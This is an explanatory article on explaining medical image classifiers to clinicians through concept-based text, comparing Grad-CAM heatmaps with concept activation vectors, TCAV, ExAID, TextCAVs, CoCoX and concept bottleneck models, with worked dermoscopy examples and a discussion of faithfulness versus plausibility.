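# Explaining medical image classifiers to clinicians in words: text explanations built from concept scores

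## What a concept-based text explanation is, and how it differs from a heatmap

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image one label from a fixed list. In medicine, the image may be a chest X-ray, a brain scan or a close-up photograph of a mole, and the label is a diagnosis. Most such classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from large collections of labelled images and return a diagnosis without reasons. A concept-based text explanation gives reasons in words. It relies on *concepts*, which are named clinical features that doctors already use when they reason about a diagnosis. A second program measures how strongly each concept appears in the network's internal activity for one image. It then turns these measurements, called *concept scores*, into a sentence such as "melanoma, because of strong evidence of streaks and a blue-whitish veil". *ExAID* (Lucieri, Bajwa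 and colleagues, 2022) describes a system of the same name that writes such sentences about skin lesions.

Researchers explain image classifiers with *saliency maps* more often than with text. A saliency map is a heatmap over the image, marking the regions that most influenced the prediction. Patrício, Neves and Teixeira (2022), in *Explainable Deep Learning Methods in Medical Image Classification*, call visual explanations the usual first choice. A heatmap and a written explanation give a doctor different information about the same prediction, and both can mislead.

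### From pixels to a diagnosis

A colour image enters the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. In a convolutional network, long the standard design for images, the grid passes through a stack of layers. Each layer slides small filters over the output of the layer before it and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. Early filters respond to edges and spots of colour, and later filters combine many of these responses to detect larger structures. The responses of each filter form an activation map, and all the maps together make up the network's internal activity. For an image 224 pixels wide, the last maps in VGG, an older network common in explanation research, are 14 by 14 cells, so each cell corresponds to a square of 16 by 16 pixels. The final layers combine the maps into one score per diagnosis, and the network outputs the diagnosis with the highest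 score.

No one writes a rule about streaks into such a network or can read one directly from it. Singh, Sengupta and Lakshminarayanan (2020) point out in *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* that neuron weights do not translate into knowledge a person can inspect. They add that classifiers usually cannot answer "I don't know", so they give the top diagnosis even when it wins by a narrow margin. The dermatologist must still decide whether to remove the lesion, and is responsible for that decision.

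Reasons would let the dermatologist weigh the output like any other finding. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) compare this to weighing a CT scan that suggests an infection against blood tests that show no sign of one. Doctors can handle such conflicts, as they do every day, because they know what each test responds to. Critics reply that medicine already uses drugs whose mechanism nobody knows, and that a good trial is all the evidence a tool needs. Cinà and colleagues agree that trials are needed but see no reason to choose between trials and explanations. They argue that validation alone cannot prevent loss of control over a complex system, and that a user who can check the reasons behind individual predictions may catch unforeseen failures.

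### The criteria dermatologists look for

Melanoma makes up only about 1% of the skin cancers diagnosed in the United States but causes most skin-related deaths there, according to Lucieri and colleagues. Dermatologists examine suspicious moles by dermoscopy, a non-invasive technique that helps to tell benign from malignant lesions (Kato, Horimoto and colleagues, 2019, *Dermoscopy of Melanoma and Non-melanoma Skin Cancers*). The instrument, a magnifier with its own light, shows structures that the naked eye misses. The 7-point checklist, which dates from 1998, is one of the simplest schemes for scoring these structures. The table lists its points from *Seven Point Checklist* (De Rosa, Russo and colleagues) and paraphrases the definitions in *Dermoscopy of early melanomas* (Tognetti, Cartocci and colleagues, 2021).

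| Criterion | Points | What the dermatologist sees |
|---|---|---|
| Atypical pigment network | 2 | A mesh of lines with uneven colour, thickness and spacing |
| Blue-whitish veil | 2 | An irregular blue patch under a whitish haze |
| Atypical vascular pattern | 2 | Blood vessels of two or more shapes, or milky-red areas |
| Irregular streaks | 1 | Brown to black lines or finger-like projections at the edge, of varying length and thickness |
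| Irregular dots and globules | 1 | Round to oval brown or black spots of mixed size, unevenly spread |
| Irregular blotches | 1 | Dark areas without structure, several of them or one off centre |
| Regression structures | 1 | White scar-like areas, blue pepper-like granules, or both |

A total of 3 or more makes a lesion suspicious. On the 342 lesions in the original study, that threshold caught 95% of the melanomas and cleared 75% of the benign moles. A later version counts a lesion as suspicious if it meets any one criterion, and the share of benign moles it clears (its specificity) falls to between 45% and 48%.

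The running example is a lesion that De Rosa and colleagues score. It has an atypical network (2 points), a blue-whitish veil in the centre (2 points) and finger-like projections at the bottom right, which count as streaks (1 point). The total is 5, and the laboratory confirmed a melanoma 0.8 mm thick.

Few lesions are this clear. Tognetti and colleagues asked 106 experienced dermatologists to assess 268 early melanomas, chosen because they were hard to tell from benign moles. The dermatologists reported an atypical network in 72% to 81% of evaluations, depending on the part of the body, but a blue-whitish veil in only 34% to 41%. Lucieri and colleagues write that physicians have not agreed on common definitions, and that different schools interpret the same terms differently. Any program trained to detect "streaks" learns from labels based on judgements like these.

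### How a heatmap is made

The most direct way to make a heatmap is occlusion. A program covers a small part of the image with a grey patch, runs the classifier again and records how far the melanoma score falls. It repeats this across the image and colours each spot by the size of the fall. Singh and colleagues note that covering one pixel at a time can take hours for a single image, which is why researchers use larger patches.

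Gradients are faster. The gradient of a score with respect to some number inside the network is the amount by which the score would change if that number rose slightly, and one backward pass through the network yields the gradients for all pixels at once. The resulting maps are sharp, but they tend to look nearly the same whichever class one asks about. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, avoided this by working with the last activation maps instead of the pixels, and their method is now the most used. For a class $c$ with score $y^c$ and activation maps $A^k$ of $Z$ cells each, it computes

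$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right).$$

The weight $\alpha_k^c$ is the average gradient over map $k$, so a filter whose activity raises the melanoma score gets a large positive weight. The second formula multiplies each map by its weight, adds up the results, and sets negative values to zero (the ReLU), which leaves only evidence in favour of the class. The program then stretches this 14 by 14 grid over the photograph, so the heatmap looks smooth but shows no finer detail than the grid.

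### What the heatmap leaves out

Suppose a classifier labels the example lesion a melanoma, and the Grad-CAM map is bright over the centre and the lower right. The dermatologist learns that the score was sensitive to those two areas, one containing the veil and the other the streaks. The map does not show whether the network recognised either feature. It would look the same whether the network had responded to the veil, to the average darkness of the area, or to a reflection of the lamp.

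Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, illustrates the problem with a photograph of a dog, for which the maps supporting "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" are almost identical. Grad-CAM separates the classes well in Selvaraju and colleagues' picture of a cat and a dog, where the cat map covers only the cat. That helps when the classes occupy different parts of the picture, but melanoma and benign mole are competing names for the same patch of skin. Cinà and colleagues argue more generally that a single pixel has no meaning of its own, so when a map highlights a kidney, nobody can tell whether the model recognised a kidney there. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, describe this as the gap between where a model "looks" and what it "sees".

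Heatmaps are often poor even at showing location. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026) compared heatmaps with expert outlines on 165 scans in which the tumour filled on average 1.6% of the image. The maps were often diffuse and frequently missed small tumours, and for some networks they highlighted the border of the image. They still depended on what the networks had learned, because they changed almost completely when the researchers replaced the learned weights of the deeper layers with random ones. A map can therefore reflect what a network has learned without being evidence that the diagnosis rests on the tumour.

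To produce a concept-based text for the example lesion, a program checks whether the same internal activity contains the pattern typical of images with streaks. It usually does this by looking for a direction in that activity, a *concept activation vector* (CAV), that separates images with the concept from images without it. The program repeats this for each concept on its list and then writes, for example, "strong evidence of streaks and blue-whitish veil". The dermatologist can then compare this claim, written in familiar terms, with the lesion.

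The sentence, by contrast, does not tell the dermatologist where the streaks are. In *ViConEx-Med*, Patrício, Teixeira and Neves (2025) criticise most concept methods for treating concepts as numbers with no location. Some systems therefore show both concepts and their locations. ExAID draws a separate map for each concept beside its text, and in *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) build heatmaps from concepts that their method discovers automatically.

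### Explaining a finished model, or building one that explains itself

Saliency maps and ExAID's sentences are both *post-hoc* explanations, which are generated after the classifier has been trained and do not change it. The alternative is a model that is interpretable by design. A *concept bottleneck model*, for example, first predicts concepts such as streaks and veil, then computes a diagnosis such as melanoma from them. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) notes that the standard version needs dense concept labels and complete retraining, which makes it hard to apply to networks that clinics already have.

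Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions call for models that are interpretable by design. She reasons that a post-hoc explanation that matched the original model perfectly would be the original model, so every such explanation must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation is right 90% of the time, the user does not know when to distrust it. She is mainly criticizing explanations that use a second model to imitate the first. A concept text reports a few measurements instead of imitating the model, and its typical weakness is omission. If the network relied on a ruler placed beside the mole, a text built from a list of dermoscopic criteria would not mention it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, also treat interpretability by design as a claim that needs the same tests as any post-hoc method.

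Explanations also differ in scope. A *local* explanation covers one prediction, such as the one for the example lesion. A *global* explanation covers the model's overall behaviour, for instance that streaks tend to raise the melanoma score across a set of images. A clinician seeing a patient needs the local explanation, because the global one can be true even if streaks played no part in that patient's score.

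Jacovi and Goldberg mainly address the confusion between two virtues of an explanation. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which it reflects what the model's prediction depended on. *Plausibility* is the degree to which it convinces a human reader. They consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation perhaps the worst case, because the reader acts on it. They also hold that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, since anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. A dermatologist who finds a sentence sensible has therefore judged only its plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, and researchers still disagree on how to measure it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes several indirect tests whose results can vary with the task and the model.

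### What has to hold before a sentence deserves trust

The sentence about the example lesion attributes the melanoma diagnosis to strong evidence of streaks and blue-whitish veil. Three links connect that sentence to the diagnosis, and each can fail on its own.

A concept named in the explanation must be present in the image, which the dermatologist can check here by looking for projections at the edge and a haze over the centre. Familiar words do not guarantee that an explanation is accurate. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) tested concept explanations on four sets of retinal images and found that their accuracy varied with the concept, the dataset and how the system obtained its concepts. For well-defined parts of the retina, explanations from a model that outlines visible structures were generally more accurate than those from a model that matches images with words.

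The network must also have used the concept, and looking at the lesion cannot show whether it did. A network that has learned to respond to edges and dark lines will carry information about streaks whether or not that information affects the melanoma score. Lucieri and colleagues recall a classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. Its internal activity may well have contained "pointed ears", and a text that named the ears would have described the animal correctly but given the wrong reason for the decision. When a text describes the image correctly but names a concept the network did not use, it is the plausible but unfaithful explanation that Jacovi and Goldberg warn about.

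Finally, the sentence must report the scores correctly. Scores are continuous, so somebody has to choose the threshold at which one counts as "strong evidence". The wording must also distinguish evidence for the diagnosis from evidence against it. With fixed rules, this link is the easiest to verify, because anyone with the scores can apply the rules and check the sentence.

An accurate and faithful sentence may not help the doctor decide if it only lists what the dermatologist had already seen. Explanations can also improve decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text-processing system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights are unrelated to how the system works. Better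 decisions therefore don't prove that an explanation is faithful, and only an experiment with readers can show whether decisions improve.

### Why a language model's rationale is a different thing

A language model can also write "melanoma, because there are streaks and a blue-whitish veil" when given only the photograph and the label "melanoma". This kind of explanation is called a *free-text rationale*. *Attentive Explanations* (2016) distinguishes introspective explanations, which reflect a network's decision process, from justifications, which cite evidence for the decision as a person would. For example, "This person is skiing because he is on a snowy hill wearing skis" is a justification. A justification can be clearer to a lay reader than an introspective explanation, but even when it is entirely true, it may not describe what the network did.

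In *Explaining Chest X-ray Pathologies in Natural Language*, Kayser, Emde and colleagues (2022) assembled over 38,000 written explanations of chest X-ray findings to train models to write more. According to *WeNLEX* (2026), these explanations were drawn from radiologists' reports using extraction rules and an automatic labeller. A model trained on them learns how radiologists justify a finding. Because such examples don't record what a particular classifier computed, Jacovi and Goldberg say that text generators trained on human explanations carry no guarantee of faithfulness.

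Even when one model produces both the answer and the reasoning, the reasoning may not reflect how the model reached the answer. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) tested two medical models that take images and text. It inserted altered reasoning and checked whether the answer changed to match. If it did, the model might be reasoning from the inserted text or only deferring to whatever text it receives, and the study aimed to distinguish the two. The models relied on the text even more when the image was removed.

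A free-text rationale and a concept-based sentence can be word for word the same. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) warns that an end user may find it impossible to tell such explanations apart. But a mistake has different implications in each. If the concept-based sentence names streaks and the lesion has none, something went wrong in the classifier's internal activity or in the reading of it, and the dermatologist has reason to recheck the diagnosis. If a free-text rationale contains the same mistake, the error may come only from the language model.

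## Reading clinical concepts out of a trained network

A trained skin lesion classifier has outputs for melanoma and nevus (an ordinary mole) but none for streaks. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced the concept activation vector (CAV) in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* as a way to get an output for a concept like streaks. ExAID builds on their method.

### From example images to a concept score

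The researcher first collects the images. Kim and colleagues took some of theirs from an image search engine, used random photographs as counterexamples, and in one test needed only 30 pictures per concept. Skin lesions are harder because nobody can photograph streaks apart from the lesion. Lucieri, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers*, therefore compared whole lesions with and without each concept. They used 200 images from PH² and 823 from derm7pt, two public collections with concept labels. Of the derm7pt lesions, 237 have irregular streaks and 182 have a blue-whitish veil. PH² has only 30 lesions with streaks and does not separate regular from irregular ones.

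Each image then passes through the network up to one chosen layer, where its activations are recorded. The last maps in VGG have 14 by 14 cells for each of 512 filters, so each image becomes a list of 100,352 numbers, or a point in a space with that many dimensions. A linear classifier is fitted to separate the streaks images from the others with a flat boundary, which is defined by one weight per dimension and a bias $b_C$. The weight vector is perpendicular to the boundary and points towards the streaks side. Scaled to length 1, it is the CAV, $v_C$. With a few hundred images in so many dimensions, many boundaries separate the two sets about equally well, so repeated runs can give different CAVs.

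To score a new image $x$, the program takes its activity at the same layer, $f_l(x)$, and computes

$$s_C(x) = v_C \cdot f_l(x) + b_C.$$

The result is positive if the image falls on the streaks side of the boundary, and it grows with the distance from the boundary. A logistic function can map it to a value between 0 and 1.

An invented layer with two numbers instead of 100,352 makes the arithmetic visible. Suppose a lesion produces the activity (2.0, 1.0), the streaks direction is (0.6, 0.8), and the bias is −1.0. The raw score is

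$$0.6 \times 2.0 + 0.8 \times 1.0 - 1.0 = 1.0,$$

and the logistic score is $1/(1+e^{-1.0}) = 0.73$. That is not a 73% chance that a dermatologist would see streaks, unless somebody has checked the scores against expert labels and found that they behave that way. Lucieri and colleagues rescale the raw scores differently in ExAID and derive its thresholds from the concept training data.

How accurately a concept can be detected also depends on the layer. Kim and colleagues fitted CAVs throughout a network and tested them on held-out images. The linear classifiers detected colours well at every depth, but detected objects and people better in the later layers. ExAID tries several layers and keeps the best one for each concept, so its scores for streaks and veil may come from different layers of the same network.

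A CAV captures whatever distinguishes the two sets of images, so a direction named "streaks" may respond to more than streaks. Kim and colleagues built a "CEO" direction from photographs of executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The top three pictures showed pinstripes, presumably because executives wear them. Similarly, if the lesions with streaks in a training set tended to be darker than the rest, a streaks direction would respond partly to darkness.

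### Whether the concept moves the diagnosis

A high concept score shows that the activity resembles that of images with streaks. It does not show whether streaks raise or lower the score of the predicted class. For that, the program computes a *directional derivative*. It takes the part of the network after layer $l$, which turns activity into a score $h_{l,k}$ for class $k$, and works out how that score would change if the activity moved slightly along the CAV:

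$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}(f_l(x) + \epsilon v_C) - h_{l,k}(f_l(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C.$$

Grad-CAM starts from the same kind of gradient but averages it over each activation map to draw a heatmap. Here the program takes the dot product of the gradient and the CAV, which gives a single number for the concept.

Suppose the classifier labels the invented lesion a nevus, and the gradient of the nevus score is (−0.5, 0.1). The derivative in the streaks direction is $-0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = -0.22$. Moving the activity by 0.1 in that direction would lower the nevus score by about 0.022, so streaks count against nevus. The classifier still labels the lesion a nevus because other parts of the activity outweigh the streaks. ExAID uses the sign of this derivative to tell evidence for the diagnosis from evidence against it.

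An explanation needs both the concept score and the derivative. A second lesion with activity (0.2, 0.1) has a raw streaks score of −0.8 and a logistic score of 0.31, so it probably has no streaks. If the gradient is the same as for the first lesion, the derivative is still −0.22. An explanation based on the derivative alone would then cite streaks as evidence against nevus in a lesion that probably has none.

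Mincu, Baur and colleagues (2020), in *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records*, applied the method to hospital records instead of images and measured a concept's presence in the network's activity separately from its effect on the prediction. Their network predicted acute kidney injury 48 hours ahead from hourly data on medication, laboratory results and vital signs. One concept was treatment with NSAIDs, a class of painkillers that can harm the kidneys. The network's activity moved somewhat further towards this concept shortly before the injury, but the concept had only a small effect on the prediction, as measured by the derivative. They found no direction for patient sex that performed better than chance. They warned against concluding that the network ignored sex, since a poor choice of patients or time window could have produced the same result.

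The derivative describes an infinitesimal step from one image's activity. It does not measure the share of the diagnosis that streaks account for. It also does not predict the effect of removing the streaks entirely from the photograph, because that would be a large step and would probably change the activity along more than one direction.

### From one image to a whole class

Kim and colleagues wanted to describe classes rather than single images, so they counted. Their score, TCAV (for "testing with CAVs"), is the fraction of images of a class for which the derivative is positive:

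$$\mathrm{TCAV} = \frac{n^{+}}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of images labelled $k$ and $n^{+}$ is the number of those with a positive derivative along the CAV. If streaks raise the nevus score in 30 of 200 nevi, the TCAV score is 0.15. The count ignores the size of each derivative, so a concept with a tiny but consistent effect can score 1.

Any two sets of images yield a CAV, even sets chosen at random. Kim and colleagues therefore refitted each CAV, typically 500 times, against different random counterexamples, and kept a concept only if its scores differed significantly from 0.5, the score for a meaningless direction. In one layer of a standard photograph classifier, "dotted" had scored high for zebras but failed this test, so they discarded it.

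They also tested TCAV on networks whose reliance on two cues, a caption and the picture itself, could be checked independently. They wrote captions into photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks, each with a different share of wrong captions. They then tested the networks on photographs without captions to see which cue each had relied on. All four relied mainly on the picture for cabs. For cucumbers, the balance varied from network to network, and the TCAV scores followed it closely.

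Saliency maps of the same networks were much less informative. Fifty online workers used them to rate how important the picture and the caption were to the network. They identified the more important one 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. The workers were not clinicians, and neither of the two map types was Grad-CAM. But their task was far simpler than judging whether a network used a blue-whitish veil, because the picture and the caption occupy different places.

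Kim and colleagues then applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). For grade 4, the concepts with high TCAV scores were the ones doctors use. For grade 1, aneurysms scored high although they indicate a more severe grade, and the network did often mistake grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell the model to give aneurysms less weight at grade 1.

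### The test on skin lesions

The 2020 study by Lucieri and colleagues applied this method to dermoscopy, and ExAID builds on that work. The team deliberately used an existing classifier, one network from a successful entry to a 2017 skin lesion competition. A Brazilian group had trained it on 9,640 images to distinguish melanoma, nevus and seborrheic keratosis (a harmless growth). For each concept, the researchers fitted 20 CAVs on different random splits of the images. For comparison, they fitted 50 meaningless CAVs on images with randomly assigned labels.

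With the CAVs from derm7pt, the results agreed with textbook dermatology. A typical pigment network, regular streaks, and regular dots and globules raised the nevus score and lowered the melanoma score. An atypical network, irregular streaks, irregular dots and globules, regression structures and a blue-whitish veil had the opposite effect. The PH² results showed the same pattern where there was one, but the dataset had so few positive examples that many of its concept classifiers were barely more accurate than the random ones. The researchers dropped the concept classifiers with an accuracy below 55%.

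Lucieri and colleagues conclude that the network uses the criteria as doctors do, but their result could also come from the correlation between the criteria and the diagnosis. Irregular streaks are more common in melanomas than in ordinary moles, so a direction that separates lesions with and without them also partly separates melanomas from moles. Moving along that direction would raise the melanoma score even if the network did not detect streaks. The comparison with random labels cannot rule this out, because random labels have no relation to the diagnosis. Mincu and colleagues reduced the same risk by matching patients with and without a concept on age, sex, length of stay and other characteristics, and where possible on outcome. A skin lesion study could match on diagnosis by comparing melanomas with and without irregular streaks.

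### Features that come in degrees

Streaks are recorded as present or absent, but a pathologist who grades breast cancer looks at how large, irregular and dark the cell nuclei are. Splitting such measurements into "large" and "small" loses information. Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018), in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, replaced the linear classifier with a linear regression. They measured the nuclei in 300 patches of breast tissue and fitted a vector that predicts each measurement from the network's activity. This *regression concept vector* points in the direction in which the measurement grows fastest, and the directional derivative works as before.

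They also changed the summary score, so that it takes account of the size of the derivatives and of how well the network encodes the feature:

$$Br = R^2 \times \frac{\hat{\mu}}{\hat{\sigma}}.$$

Here $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the measurement that the regression captures, and $\hat{\mu}$ and $\hat{\sigma}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the derivatives over the test images. A concept gets a score near zero if the regression fits badly or if the derivatives scatter widely. Dividing the scores by the largest absolute value scales them to between −1 and 1.

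Graziani and colleagues tested this on a network that detects tumour tissue in lymph node samples with 92% accuracy. Contrast within the nuclei favoured "tumour", with a TCAV score of 0.75 and a $Br$ of 0.25. This fits the grading rules, which treat unusually dark nuclei as a warning sign. A texture measure called correlation, which is high when neighbouring pixels have related brightness, counted strongly against "tumour", with a TCAV score of 0.1 and a $Br$ of −1. A concept can pass TCAV's significance test even when the regression fits it poorly. The regression could hardly predict the Euler coefficient, a shape measure, so the vector for that measure was close to a random direction. It still passed the test, but its $Br$ was about zero.

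The approach requires concepts that can be measured. Lucieri and colleagues considered it for skin lesions but rejected it because dermoscopic concepts are hard to express as quantities.

### Directions from words instead of labelled images

The main burden of this approach is labeling images with concepts. ExAID's largest source provided 6,475 suitable images with a diagnosis, but PH² and derm7pt together provided only 1,023 images with concept labels. An expert would have to go through the images again for each additional concept.

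A vision-language model makes it possible to describe a concept in words instead of collecting example images. Its image encoder and text encoder are trained together on captioned images, so that they produce similar lists of numbers for a picture and a fitting description. CLIP is the best-known example. The list for the phrase "pleural effusion" (fluid around the lungs) can therefore stand in for a set of example images. However, this list belongs to the vision-language model's space, which differs from that of the classifier under study.

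Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024), in *TextCAVs*, bridge the two spaces with a linear map $h$. They pass a large number of images through both models and train $h$ to predict the classifier's features from those of the vision-language model, which takes no concept labels. A second map runs in the opposite direction, and the training penalises round trips that do not end where they began. After that, any phrase $c$ yields a direction in the classifier's own space,

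$$v_c = h(\Psi(c)),$$

where $\Psi$ is the text encoder. Testing a new concept takes only the time to type it.

To check whether this reveals what a classifier relies on, Nicolson and colleagues deliberately trained a flawed one. They removed every patient who had atelectasis (a collapsed lung) but no support device, such as a tube or pacemaker, from a chest X-ray collection. In the remaining training data, a device accompanied every case of atelectasis. They then ranked 5,000 sentences from radiology reports by their directional derivative for atelectasis. Of the top 50, 44 mentioned support devices and only two concerned atelectasis itself. For a classifier trained on the full collection, 13 of the top 50 mentioned support devices. The explanations for sound classifiers were also noisy. For example, a sentence about a broken sternal wire ranked among the top five for "no finding". The researchers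 could not tell whether the classifier, the map or the gradient caused the noise.

TextCAVs uses the network's last layer before the output, where the remaining computation is linear, so the gradient and the derivative are the same for every image. This is convenient for finding faults in a classifier, because the method needs no images once $h$ exists. But the derivative contains no information about an individual patient, so any patient-specific content in a sentence about one X-ray would have to come from the concept scores.

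CoCoX, by contrast, explains single images. Sadashivaiah, Yan and Hendler (2024), in *Explaining Chest X-ray Pathology Models using Textual Concepts*, define each concept direction as the difference between two encoded phrases, one describing a chest X-ray with the finding and one describing an X-ray with no finding. Their bank holds 192 concepts, 174 from a collection that radiologists annotated and the rest from ChatGPT. For a given X-ray, the program moves the classifier's activity into the space of the vision-language model, adds a weighted mixture of concept directions, moves the result back and reads off the new prediction:

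$$y_p = g\big(p_{out}(p_{in}(f(x)) + w \cdot C)\big).$$

Here $f(x)$ is the activity, $p_{in}$ and $p_{out}$ are the two translations, $C$ is the concept bank and $g$ is the classifier's final stage. The program adjusts the weights $w$ until the prediction changes to a chosen diagnosis, while penalties keep most weights near zero and the total change small. A large weight means that the concept contributed heavily to changing the prediction, for example from "no finding" to "enlarged heart". CoCoX searches for a combination of finite steps that changes the prediction, whereas a directional derivative measures the effect of one infinitesimal step along one concept.

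As a check, Sadashivaiah and colleagues added the name of the target disease to the bank, and it received the largest weight in 98% to 100% of cases, depending on the disease. This shows that the search works, but the classifier was built directly on the vision-language model, so no translation was needed. With an independent classifier, the results depend on how well the translation preserves meaning, and the concept directions can be no better than the vision-language model's representation of the words.

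### Finding the concept in the picture

*Concept localisation maps*, which ExAID shows beside its text, add the image location that the scores described so far lack. *Explaining AI-based Decision Support Systems using Concept Localization Maps* (Lucieri, Bajwa and colleagues, 2020) adapts two heatmap techniques to explain the concept score instead of the diagnosis. The occlusion version covers patches of the image and measures how each one changes the concept score, such as the score for streaks. The gradient version keeps the tenth of the activity with the largest weights in the CAV and traces it back to the pixels.

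Few medical images come with outlines for every concept, so the researchers generated 7,500 pictures of large shapes containing smaller ones, loosely modelled on skin lesions. Combinations of the small shapes determined the class. In the network with the best maps, the occlusion version recovered an average of 68% of a concept's area, and more than 80% for most of the concepts that mattered to the class. The gradient versions recovered 36% and 38%. Even the occlusion maps matched the true outlines poorly, with an overlap of 26% of the combined area, partly because the patches are coarse. ExAID later replaced the black patches with softly blurred ones, because hard edges create images unlike any the network has seen.

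The maps also showed that some concepts did not match their labels. In a network trained to tell men from women in photographs, the map for "sideburns" covered the whole beard, and the one for "bald" often highlighted hats. Lucieri and colleagues suggest that the network had learned facial hair in general, because telling its styles apart would not have helped with the task. The concept classifiers for facial hair were all more than 80% accurate, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. In dermatology, a "streaks" map that covers the whole edge of a lesion would be a similar warning, though a map in the right place would confirm only where the concept score comes from.

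### Making the diagnosis depend on the concepts

All these methods describe a classifier without changing it. A concept bottleneck instead makes the concepts part of the classifier's computation, and it can be built in several ways.

| Approach | What computes the diagnosis | Role of the concept scores |
|---|---|---|
| CAV explanation, as in ExAID | The original classifier, unchanged | They describe its activity |
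| Post-hoc bottleneck | A new final layer on the original network | They are the layer's only input |
| Post-hoc bottleneck with residual | A new final layer on the original network | They are part of the input, beside the raw activity |
| Ordinary concept bottleneck | A network trained on concepts and diagnoses | They are the only input to the final stage |

*Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) describes how to convert an existing network into a concept bottleneck model. The CAVs for all concepts are stacked into a matrix $C$, called a *concept bank*. According to *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), multiplying the bank by the network's features, $C f(x)$, gives one value per concept, and a single new layer computes the diagnosis from these values. If that layer is linear, the contribution of streaks to the melanoma score is the streaks value times its weight.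 Calculating the contributions requires no derivative, and they add up to the class score apart from a constant.

However, the converted model is a different classifier, so its explanations apply to its own diagnoses, not to those of the original network, which may have used information outside the concept list. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) lists loss of accuracy among the drawbacks of the conversion and adds that the variant with concepts from text works only if the network is CLIP's image encoder.

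The residual variant wins the accuracy back by giving the final layer the raw activity $a$ as well as the concept values $\hat{c}$. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) writes it as

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}\big([\hat{c} \mid a]\,W^\top + b\big)$$

and notes the cost in faithfulness. Some of the evidence now bypasses the concepts, so a sentence that lists them may leave out what decided the case, as ExAID's can.

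In an ordinary concept bottleneck model, researchers train the concept stage on labelled concepts. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) points out that a user can then change a predicted concept value. For example, a dermatologist who sees no streaks can set the value for streaks to zero and see how the diagnosis changes. The paper also compares such models with linear classifiers fitted to a standard network after training. On one task, the average correlation between predicted and true concept values was 0.84 for the bottleneck models and 0.72 for the linear classifiers. This is a reason to train with the clinical vocabulary from the start if it is known in advance.

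Two such models exist for skin lesions. *Coherent Concept-based Explanations in Medical Image* (Patrício, Neves and Teixeira, 2023) gives each of eight dermoscopic concepts its own filter and computes the diagnosis from a weighted sum of the filters' average responses. Training penalises responses outside the lesion, so each filter also provides a usable map. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), the final step is to diagnose melanoma if the system detects at least two melanoma characteristics, such as an atypical network and a blue-whitish veil. A doctor can apply this rule by hand. The training used concept annotations by 14 dermatologists for 3,611 images, more than three times as many images as ExAID had.

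A bottleneck ensures that the diagnosis passes through the concept values, but those values may not mean what their names suggest. They can also carry other information about the image, a problem known as leakage.

### What cheaper labels change

Since 2025, researchers have extracted concept labels from existing medical text on a scale no annotation project could match. Nie, He and colleagues (2025) collected 23 million captioned images from scientific articles for *An Explainable Biomedical Foundation Model via Large-Scale Concept-Enhanced Vision-Language Pre-training*. A program picked out the medical terms in each caption and linked them to a standard medical dictionary. Their model, ConceptCLIP, learned to match whole images with captions and image regions with single terms. It can score a concept in a new image without any examples, by checking which of several candidate phrases fits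 best. Averaged over tests in dermatology, pathology, breast ultrasound and chest CT, it labelled concepts about 10% better than two earlier medical models of its kind. A bottleneck built on it diagnosed about as well as conventional fully trained networks in most settings, and sometimes better. Users must still supply the list of concepts, and Nie and colleagues acknowledge that rare diseases may be missing from the data.

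ConceptCLIP's scores describe the image as ConceptCLIP encodes it, so a sentence made from them would not explain the diagnosis of a classifier that a hospital already runs. A researcher could still use the scores to sort images into those with and without streaks, without manual annotation, and then fit CAVs for the hospital's classifier on the sorted images. Errors in ConceptCLIP's labels would then affect the CAVs.

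Radiology reports are an even closer source, because a radiologist wrote each one about a particular scan. *Auditable CT phenotyping through report-derived radiological observations* (Wu, Witschey and colleagues, 2026) extracted 376,194 distinct observations from the reports of 38,317 patients and turned each into a direction. The model detected findings in new scans without hand-labelled examples, but only moderately well. On chest scans from one of its training sources, it ranked a scan with a finding above a scan without it 75% of the time on average, where chance is 50%. On scans from other institutions, it did so 68% to 69% of the time.

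With so many named directions, Wu and colleagues could find the phrase that best matched what a predictor had learned for each of 221 diagnoses in the patients' records. The same phrase, about calcium deposits in the aorta and coronary arteries, was the best match for 20 diagnoses, including osteoporosis, urinary tract infection and major depression. Such deposits accumulate with age, so the predictors may have been estimating the patient's age. For 86 diagnoses, the team then restricted the predictors to observations that clinicians had specified as relevant evidence. This did not reduce accuracy, as the average ranking figure was 75.1%, compared with 74.1% before. The step still required clinicians, but they judged phrases instead of labelling scans.

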